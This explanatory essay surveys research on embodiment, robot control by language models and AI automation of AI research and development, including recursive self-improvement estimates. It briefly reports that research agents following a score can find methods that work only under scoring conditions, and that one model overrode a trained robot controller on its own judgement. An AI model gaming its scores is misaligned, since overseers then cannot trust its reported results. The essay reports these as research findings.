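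This is strong evidence against the claim that such tasks require touch. It's much weaker evidence against Brooks's forecast, which concerns robots in real use, because a robot that fails almost half the time and may work on only one lock is far from ready to sell. The match experiment fits both sides. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, but she could still sense forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch. She took four times as long, and robots without touch are typically three to ten times slower than people. Cameras alone may let robots do many tasks, but not quickly and reliably.

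### Whether better language models will help robots

Michael argues that better language models seldom lead to better robots, even though every VLA contains a language model. The language models inside robots are small and far from the frontier. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once a model can reliably tell a plate from a stove, she says, a better one adds little, because the hard part is movement. Robotics companies mostly progress by scaling up their own models on their own recordings.

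The Robot Olympics result fits her account, since a vision-language model without robot experience solved none of the tasks even after the same task-specific training. π0.7 complicates it slightly, because its image generator had learned from large amounts of web images and video, and Ai and colleagues say the images it generates help the robot follow instructions and generalise. So general models may contribute more than object recognition.

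Michael thinks a later frontier model could still speed up robotics suddenly. It might become fast enough to control a robot's movements directly. Before then, it might make the decisions and use a VLA to carry them out. Anthropic has found that language models handle objects far better through a VLA than by direct control, though the VLA still does better overall without their supervision. A frontier model might also build simulations with accurate friction, extract movements from existing videos, or invent better training methods. A robotics company could then use the model to produce, in weeks, training data that would have taken years to collect by teleoperation. Forecasts based on how fast companies collect recordings would not account for this sudden increase.

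Some of this may have begun. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that as it scaled up its models, they became able to learn from videos of people. If that continues, the years of video online could become more useful even if nobody first works out how to extract exact finger positions from them. But this gain came from scaling robot models, the ordinary path that Michael expects a frontier model to bypass.

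One of her own doubts is that robots may need more real-world data than any frontier model could infer, including data that people can collect only through slow, boring work. She sees possible evidence for this in the fact that coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically accelerated robotics. Ordinary scaling might also produce human-level robots before frontier models make much difference.

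Her claim about the present would be fairly easy to test. A company could train two VLAs on the same robot recordings, one built on a small language model and the other on a much larger one, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks with enough computing power to run both at the same speed. If the larger model did no better, the bottleneck would lie elsewhere, as she believes. Her prediction about the future is harder to test in advance, but the sudden jump she describes would be recognisable because robots would improve sharply soon after the release of a new frontier model, without a correspondingly large collection of new recordings.

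## Whether a system without a body can be generally intelligent

A frontier model that can't clear a table lacks a skill that most ten-year-olds have. Whether it also lacks intelligence depends on why it fails. It may know what to do but lack hands, or it may know only roughly where the plates are. Engineers can fix the first problem by connecting the model to a robot. If the model still fails with a working robot, the cause may be poor understanding.

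### The case for leaving the body out

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article that credits current language models with general intelligence, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence does not require a body. A reader quotes their argument in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence", and that people who demand a body only of AI are biased in favour of humans.

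Hawking's case is stronger evidence than the alien's because it is real. It shows that someone can lose almost all movement and keep a first-rate mind. But he had walked, written and handled objects for about twenty years before his illness, so his case can't show that a mind could develop without a body. Children born with severe muscle diseases are better evidence, since some never crawl and still grow up with normal intelligence. But these children can still see, hear and feel, and they can ask someone to repeat an action for them, such as dropping a spoon.

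Will Conner, who posted the quotation, thought the charge of bias was unfair. He pointed out that nobody serious demands a human body and that many people happily call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, people demand some kind of body because general intelligence requires an agent to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. An agent at a computer arguably does this already when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Conner also noticed a shift from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". The alien on the radio might be brilliant and still be unable to do many of the things we can.

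Another reader, Daniel Story, turned to the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This makes humans the standard, so it is odd to dismiss an objection for doing the same. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, the alien does not meet their definition. They could reply that "almost all" allows exceptions, but everything people do with their hands is a very large exception. They could also deny that motor control is cognitive, but that is the point in dispute.

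They also imagine an entity that never moves but answers any question accurately, and we would surely call it intelligent. Those questions could include ones about movement. For example, someone could show the entity a picture from a robot's camera and ask how far, and in which direction, the gripper must travel to reach the plate. If its answers were always right, an assistant could type them in one at a time and the robot would slowly clear the table. The entity therefore has all the understanding it needs to control a body. The example doesn't show whether a language model has this understanding too, but researchers can find out by giving the model a robot to control and waiting for its answers.

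A person with severe paralysis would be a fair comparison in such a test. By watching the robot's camera and dictating its movements, she could almost certainly steer it along a corridor and through the second door on the left. She couldn't dictate the force for each of a humanoid's 29 joints, but neither could anyone else, because even people who can stand up don't know what forces their joints apply. If a model can't find the door, it lacks something that she has, but if it can't set the joint forces, it may lack only practised control of movement, which Hawking's case suggests a person can do without.

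### LeCun's cats and ten-year-olds

Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument on the other side. In an interview recorded when GPT-4 was still a leading model (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he observed that language models could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He said they also couldn't clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old learns in one go. At a conference in Paris in 2026, he extended the comparison to house cats, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He was more careful in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he said that current systems "don't come close" to the intelligence of animals, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning.

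LeCun thinks animals have a world model, which predicts how the present state of the world would change if the animal took a given action. An animal with such a model can imagine several sequences of actions and choose the one that leads where it wants to go. A cat presumably does something like this before it jumps onto a wardrobe. LeCun thinks infants build their world models partly by experiment. At about eight months they repeatedly throw toys off a highchair and watch them fall, and once they have learned that everything falls, a helium balloon fascinates them.

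If he is right, clumsiness is a symptom of missing knowledge about cause and effect. A system that can't predict what happens when it pushes a glass lacks knowledge it would also need to design a machine or explain an accident. UCLA Health describes a study that makes a related argument with the example of passing the salt. A person who reaches across the table draws on a lifetime of bodily experience, including a sense of where the hand is and what a saltshaker feels like. Today's AI systems have no equivalent.

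LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to build a world model from. He estimates that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, about 50 times as much.

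Lex Fridman, the interviewer, replied that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more knowledge than a byte of video. The calculation also doesn't account for children who are blind from birth. They get none of those 10¹⁵ bytes through their eyes, yet they still develop general intelligence. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't be what matters most, although blind children do learn a great deal by touching and moving things.

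He says that intelligence can't appear without grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated. A system that had learned by acting in a simulator might therefore meet his requirement even if it had never touched a physical object. He could agree with Chen and colleagues that a body is unnecessary, but would still disagree with them about whether models trained mainly on text and images understand the physical world.

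### Twelve models in charge of robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, put language models in control of several robots to see how far their abilities carry over. The study tested six Claude models (from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview), two models each from OpenAI and Google, and one each from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, so the results don't cover Astra.

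The simplest bodies were simulated toys, such as a pendulum to balance upright and a small machine that has to hop along. The team also invented a pinball game, TwinFlipper, so that at least one task would be new to every model. In it, the model uses flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. The more difficult bodies, also simulated, were a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm with seven. The team made less formal trials with a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2.

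The models could control these bodies in four ways:

- choose each force or movement directly;
- write a Python program that chooses them;
- design and train a controller by reinforcement learning;
- give orders to a controller that somebody else had already trained, such as one that turns "forward" into steps.

The average score across all bodies and tasks, excluding a separate set of navigation tasks, rose from 0.115 for Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, the newest. This is a large improvement, but the average combines such different results that 0.389 doesn't mean Mythos Preview completed 39 per cent of the tasks. Performance depended as much on the body and the method of control as on the model, so the separate results are more useful for identifying what the models lack.

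### When the simulator waits

A model may fail simply because it is too slow. To control a legged robot in real time, it would have to make about 83 decisions a second. Current models make between 0.2 and 0.4 when they answer without reasoning first, so they are about 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues removed this disadvantage for the toys and the legged robots by pausing the simulator while the model chose its next action. They didn't pause it for the arm, which has a fixed base and doesn't fall over during a delay.

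Even with the pauses, no model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. The four-legged robot was easier, and Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced by choosing the forces directly but couldn't make it stand up. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance. When the robot could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

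Slowness alone can't explain these failures, but they are weak evidence of poor understanding. The paralysed operator would also fail, however long the simulator waited for her. A physicist might do better by writing a program, and the models also did better when they wrote programs.

The pendulum and TwinFlipper toys gave some evidence that newer Claude models adapt better than older ones. The newer models mostly started no better, but pulled ahead in later attempts by changing their approach after seeing what went wrong. Mythos was a partial exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were sound. Learning from failure in an unfamiliar game is close to what LeCun describes infants doing with their toys, though none of the models did well at TwinFlipper when they had to work the flippers directly.

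### Finding the plate

The arm is a better test of understanding because the model doesn't have to control the joints directly. It sets which way the gripper moves, how it turns and when it closes. After every movement, the model receives new pictures of the scene and force-sensor readings, but not the positions of the objects. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen chores such as putting a plate on the stove. Most people could probably do many of these by dictating small movements and watching the result.

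The models succeeded in 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts, and Mythos had the best result, with 11 successes in 200. Many of the failures came late in the attempt. Newer models usually got the gripper to the right object and sometimes grasped it, so they had interpreted the instruction correctly and recognised the plate, but they did not accurately locate the gripper in relation to it.

The team tried several aids, and a pointing tool made a large difference. It let the model move a small red cross over the image from the gripper's camera and query the identity and distance of the object under it. With this tool, Mythos's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent, or from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts. Coloured depth maps and labels drawn over the objects made little difference.

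Both sides can cite this result. The pointing tool gave Mythos no instructions, and Mythos had no more practice at moving than before, so it must already have had much of the knowledge needed to move a plate. This fits the view that intelligence is separate from the equipment that serves it. But the depth map contained much the same information, and Mythos couldn't use it until the tool converted one point at a time into a name and a number. Even with the tool, Mythos failed about two times in three. A person sees how far away a plate is without asking, and LeCun would say this is part of understanding a scene.

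Newer models do seem to get more from images. In another experiment, the team replaced the images with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models must therefore have been getting some spatial information from the images that the descriptions left out.

### Getting lost in an office

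In the navigation tests, a trained controller handled walking. The model received images from a front-mounted camera and only had to set the four-legged robot's speed and direction. Slow reactions and a lack of motor practice are poor explanations for failure here, since the paralysed operator could do most of this work.

The eleven tasks were scored together out of 100. Mythos reached 54.1 with no limit on its reasoning, and Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 regardless of how much it reasoned. The models could walk the robot to a marked table or search a room, but they did badly when they had to keep track of where the robot was, for instance after it had turned several corners. Adding a compass that reported the robot's heading in degrees raised every model's score. Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind and above the robot raised Mythos's score by 10.7 points but lowered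 Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

One task tested planning alone. The model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every command before the robot moved, with no camera and no chance to correct mistakes. Models generally struggled at first, but Mythos did well after one practice run, and the Opus models improved more gradually. On a longer course, neither Mythos nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even with 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning one particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

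This result probably exaggerates the weakness, because small errors grow when nobody can correct them. If the robot turns three degrees too far at a corner, it will be about half a metre off course ten metres later. A person might also need many attempts at the long course, but a person who saw the robot hit a wall at the same corner each time would shorten the previous stretch or change the turn, and 20 runs give plenty of chances to do that.

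The plainest failure was on the real robot, which every model failed to steer once around the office hallway using its camera, whatever software and help the team provided. Some models passed the opening of a corridor without detecting it. Others registered a turn into the corridor that they hadn't made, then turned again and went the wrong way. The trials were informal, and the study doesn't report how many there were. But a new employee watching the same images would very likely get the robot around the loop, and the task requires no physical skill.

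Other mistakes in the office were similar. Opus 4.6 had a green cross in the middle of its view to help it steer. It detected a small bin ahead, concluded that the bin was left of the cross and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, which the team tried only on the real robot, detected its target table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped it.

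More reasoning rarely fixed such problems. For most models and tasks it made little difference or hurt performance, although Mythos gained nearly 14 points on navigation between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models also made little use of earlier exchanges. When the team deleted all but the first ten and the latest few exchanges from the record of an attempt with the arm, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Memory matters more when navigating an office, which requires keeping track of the corridors already passed, than in arm tasks, where the current view is often enough.

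These tests give LeCun's argument its best support, because the models failed at tasks that need a sense of place and a plan but very little motor skill. But the failures are evidence of a gap in understanding, not of a need for a body. A compass and a single practice run each made a large difference, which would be surprising if the models had no world model at all.

### Supervising a trained robot model

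Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained on the kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. In this setup the language model needs almost no motor practice, because it would do exactly as well as MolmoAct alone if it accepted every proposal.

On the 40 familiar tasks, all the language models did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but worse than MolmoAct alone, because they interfered when they should have left it alone. Mythos did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it acted on its own judgement too often. This is a failure to recognise when another system is doing well, a skill that managing people requires as much as controlling robots does.

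The team then devised three new kitchen tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better than MolmoAct, and Mythos succeeded in a significant share of its attempts. Newer Claude models also accepted fewer of MolmoAct's proposals than they had on the familiar tasks, so they had detected that something was wrong. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted proposals about as often as before. With only three tasks and 36 attempts for each model, the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But Mythos had no training as a robot model, and it still helped a trained one in situations that the trained one couldn't handle alone. This suggests that physical competence doesn't depend wholly on practised movement.

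### Tests since July

Astra appeared two months later and did better than these results suggested it would. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the fifth version was impressive. OpenAI had an incentive to publicise a good painting, but Astra also did well in outside tests. It briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of specialised models from companies such as Physical Intelligence.

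Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that this lead depended on the choice of tasks. Astra did extremely well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, and the specialised models were better at these. Another model would have come first if the test had included a few more tasks that required precise movements.

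This pattern suggests that Astra understands what a task requires better than it can carry it out. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested whether its success might instead come from motor habits learned in training. When Astra had to specify each joint's target angle directly, its success rate fell by 23.3 points to 20 per cent, and when it had to specify the change in each angle, the rate fell by 31.6 points to 16.7 per cent. Astra evidently has some knowledge of joints, but not enough to explain how well it does when it can reason in terms of objects and places.

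*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examined Astra's individual actions on 12 object-handling benchmarks. Without any training on the tasks, Astra reliably identified the right objects and could often recover from a failed movement. Its main weaknesses were grasping objects and lining them up. Astra also judged the actions, so the study checked its judgements against those of human annotators. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), which compares four models on another benchmark, cites earlier work that found the same gap between understanding a task and controlling movement precisely.

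In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had models control a simulated version of the same humanoid they had failed with in July. This time a separate controller kept the robot balanced, and the models wrote programs to direct it. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only its own notes and code. The test then used ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting.

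In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that nine models scored between 29.1 and 71.0 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, which suggests that navigation has become less of a problem since July. The comparison is inexact because nobody has reported how a newer model does on the office loop, and the warehouse task, which allowed five practice runs, may be easier.

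The models did worse at controlling the robot's hands. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment, the models had information that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once while handling it.

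LeCun's dishwasher example therefore still holds after more than two years of progress, and the robots had practice runs that the ten-year-old in it wouldn't need. His explanation for it looks weaker, because a model that can find its way through an unfamiliar warehouse, play a toy piano and identify the right rack for each dish has some understanding of the physical world. Its remaining failures mostly occur in the last few centimetres between the fingers and the dish, where Brooks would expect any robot without a proper sense of touch to have trouble.

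### Whether the harness is to blame

*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, draws a bolder conclusion from such cases. It requires AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most tasks that a person can, and it considers Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 just general enough to qualify. Neither can make a peanut butter sandwich, but the post attributes this to the harness rather than the model. It predicts that with a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, the same models could make one, though perhaps only after generating millions of words.

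A physical experiment by Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, shows how much a harness can matter. Astra used a pair of robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Researchers then gave it tools to adjust the speed of its movements and to send several commands without waiting for a new model reply each time. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated Astra's understanding of bottles.

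The July study is less favorable to the post, because it tested one of the models that the writer had in mind. Opus 4.6 completed fewer than 5.5 per cent of the kitchen tasks when it directed the arm itself. It did much better when MolmoAct proposed the movements, but MolmoAct did better still without Opus, which suggests that MolmoAct was responsible for most of the pair's success.

One weakness in blaming the harness for a model's failures is that a harness can contain almost anything. An engineer could write a program that makes one particular sandwich and let the language model start it. If we count any success with a better harness for the model and never count a failure against it, the claim that the harness is at fault can't be wrong, and we learn nothing about the model from it.

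The claim becomes testable if we limit what the harness may do. It could supply sensors, balance, memory and fast execution of simple movements, but the model would make every decision about which object to move, where and in what order. As in the fair test of robot models, human operators would set the standard, here working with the same pictures and the same delay between commands as the model. Several teams could improve the harness within those limits. If people succeeded and the model kept failing, the harness view would be false for that model and those tasks. If the model came to match them, the harness would have caused its earlier failures. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares one agent with and without a trained robot model, on tasks sorted by their length and by how much movement and precision they require, but it does not include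 human operators.

It is reasonable to set the harness aside in this way when assessing what a model understands, but not when applying Nilsson's employment test. A model that could make sandwiches only with equipment nobody has built can't do that job in a restaurant.

One reader of *AGI is Here* thought the sandwich was a poor example and would have used abstract work where feedback is scarce or misleading, which Opus 4.6 also did badly and where a robot would not help. The office loop is a physical task that is difficult in a somewhat similar way, because the robot gets no signal when it misses a corridor and the model may not detect its mistake until much later.

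Under the proposed test, the bottle case supports the harness view. The office loop case counts against it, at least for the July models, because the team varied the software and found no version that worked. The laundry case could support either side until someone tests whether people could load the washing machine with the humanoid's three-fingered hands.

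## Whether AI can do the research and engineering that produces better AI

A language model that can't load a washing machine might still help build an AI system that can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which a future AI system designs and develops its own successor, and suggests that capable robots might quickly follow. Later systems could then do tasks that today's can't, but only if the abilities that earn today's models high benchmark scores include those needed for AI development. There is some reason to expect that they do, since much of the work is done on a computer, where models are strongest.

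### The work of building a model

Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. The team first has to decide that this weakness deserves months of work more than the others do. It then thinks of a remedy, perhaps adding worked solutions with corrected errors to the training data, and designs an experiment to compare small models trained with and without it. An engineer writes the code, starts the training and fixes it when it crashes. If the model with the remedy scores two points higher, the team has to judge whether the gain came from the remedy or from chance. Then it has to decide whether to try the remedy on a larger model, change it or abandon it.

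Epoch AI has published a more detailed breakdown, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Its staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, and existing tests cover the work unevenly.

| Task | Main tests so far |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No standard test |
| Designing experiments | An open problem in AI safety, with a numerical score |
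| Writing code | SWE-bench and similar benchmarks; Anthropic's test of speeding up training code |
| Running and repairing experiments | CORE-Bench for rerunning published work; no standard test of repairs |
| Judging results | No standard test |
| Deciding what to do next | Anthropic's comparison of its models with its researchers |

A program can check whether code runs, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take years. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that the researchers Epoch interviewed in 2024 suggested testing AI on harder and more open-ended tasks. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing benchmarks were insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It added that the other evidence depends almost entirely on what companies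 choose to release.

### Fast code and reproduced papers

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The model gets a paper's code and data, reruns the analysis and checks that the results match. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic calls reproduction a prerequisite for original research, which seems right, but a model running a new experiment has no published number to aim for.

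Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

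The 52-fold speed-up measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how fast Claude does research. It also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same test is better evidence, because it shows that models got much better at this kind of work in under a year. But the work is very narrow, since Anthropic sets the goal in advance and measures progress by how fast the program runs.

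Repairing a training run is a less well-defined task. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days the company says this would normally take. Anthropic chose this single case, but its wider figures are consistent with it. On the most open-ended coding tasks its staff assigned, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months.

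### Research without an answer key

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. For instance, if the weak model got 60 questions in 100 right and the strong one got 80, closing half the gap would mean getting 70 right.

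Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent, proposing the hypotheses and designing every experiment themselves. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people put in over a week, but the computing cost only $18,000. This is strong evidence that agents can design useful experiments when their results are scored. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. An agent that follows a score can find a method that works only under the conditions in which it was scored, so a person still has to catch such cases.

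At OpenAI, too, people still choose the problems and set the research priorities. In September the company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

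Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions between its researchers and Claude when the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave various models the record up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

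Since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, a model could beat the researcher's choice just by suggesting something different. The company therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a researcher who always followed the model would improve on their own choice about 24 per cent of the time. The model would be most useful as a second opinion when a project had gone wrong, but the researcher would first have to suspect a problem.

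### How much of the work Claude does

These tests don't show how much of AI development consists of tasks that Claude does well. Anthropic published an estimate of this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from Epoch AI. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, devise a solution, then build, test and deploy it with nobody involved.

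According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic rated its research and development on this scale using Slack messages and other work records. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no area the company measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic, which builds Claude, produced the figure from its own records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. Work records may also miss some of the most important decisions. If two people agree over lunch to abandon a project, Slack may contain only the many messages about closing it down.

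The wording of the levels matters even more, because a task at AL4 begins with a person's instruction. The index could therefore rise from 26 to 100 per cent while people still chose every question. That would be an enormous change in how the company works, but the company would still not have a system that develops its own successor.

### A large speed-up on part of the work

A 52-fold gain on one task and a 26 per cent share of all tasks are hard to compare because one concerns speed and the other coverage. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, connects the two:

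overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks get. Suppose a new model takes 100 days of work, and AI speeds up 40 of those days 52-fold. The 40 days shrink to less than one, but the other 60 remain, so the project takes about 60.8 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up 80 of the days by the same factor, the project takes about 21.5 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. To halve the total time, AI would have to speed up about 51 of the 100 days by that factor.

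A laboratory gains more from models that are four times faster at most of its work than from models that are 52 times faster at two-fifths of it. In a project that takes 100 days without AI, a 52-fold speed-up on 40 days of the work would cut the total to about 61 days. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 60 days. A fourfold speed-up on 80 days of the work would cut the total to 40 days.

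These numbers are an illustration. Nobody has shown that AI speeds up any share of Anthropic's work 52-fold, since the real figure of 52 refers to the speed of a program. The law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but Anthropic has found that as Claude writes more code, people have more to review, and human review has become a bottleneck. If ten of the 60 remaining days were code review and the extra code tripled them, the project would take about 81 days and the speed-up would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Automated review could recover some of this loss. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

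The same arithmetic roughly suggests what the automation index might mean, if its percentages are shares of working time. If the 26 days of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, a 100-day project would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with roughly another 64 days of work without leading it. If that work also went 1.6 times as fast and the last ten days didn't change, the project would take half as long. Modest help across most of the work could matter more than near-autonomy in a quarter of it.

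### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued in October 2025 that when AI makes code easy to produce, people produce a lot of code of little value. A laboratory could therefore have AI write 90 per cent of its code, and its engineers might still be less than twice as productive.

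Kwa (2026), who works at METR but gives his own opinion, thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. If a line of code is worth as much as before, researchers are more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. Not all of his colleagues agree, and the dispute is partly about what happens when other work limits the pace. If each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and coding used to take half the time, a team whose coding now took no time could still complete only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. It could produce eight times as much code only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time.

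It probably didn't, so something else must have changed. Engineers may be writing longer or more wasteful code, in which case the eightfold rise shows little. Or they may be using code in place of other work, for example by building and testing five ideas instead of arguing about which to build. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one writer describes testing more product ideas, more cheaply, and finding good ones about as often as before. That would be a real gain, but much less than eightfold.

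Staff surveys give even larger numbers. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated about 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, since they came from informal polls on Slack and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. In its May review (2026), METR had made similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticizing its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things.

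Recursive self-improvement depends on whether the models themselves are improving faster. Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up this progress rose quickly. In July, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document on the model's abilities and risks) that the model was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, but it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

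All of these figures are the company's own. In November, METR published the first detailed outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

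A company can also progress faster by using more computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80 per cent, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that share of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate doesn't contradict the September card, but the same calculation at the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4. Ajeya Cotra, who is now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

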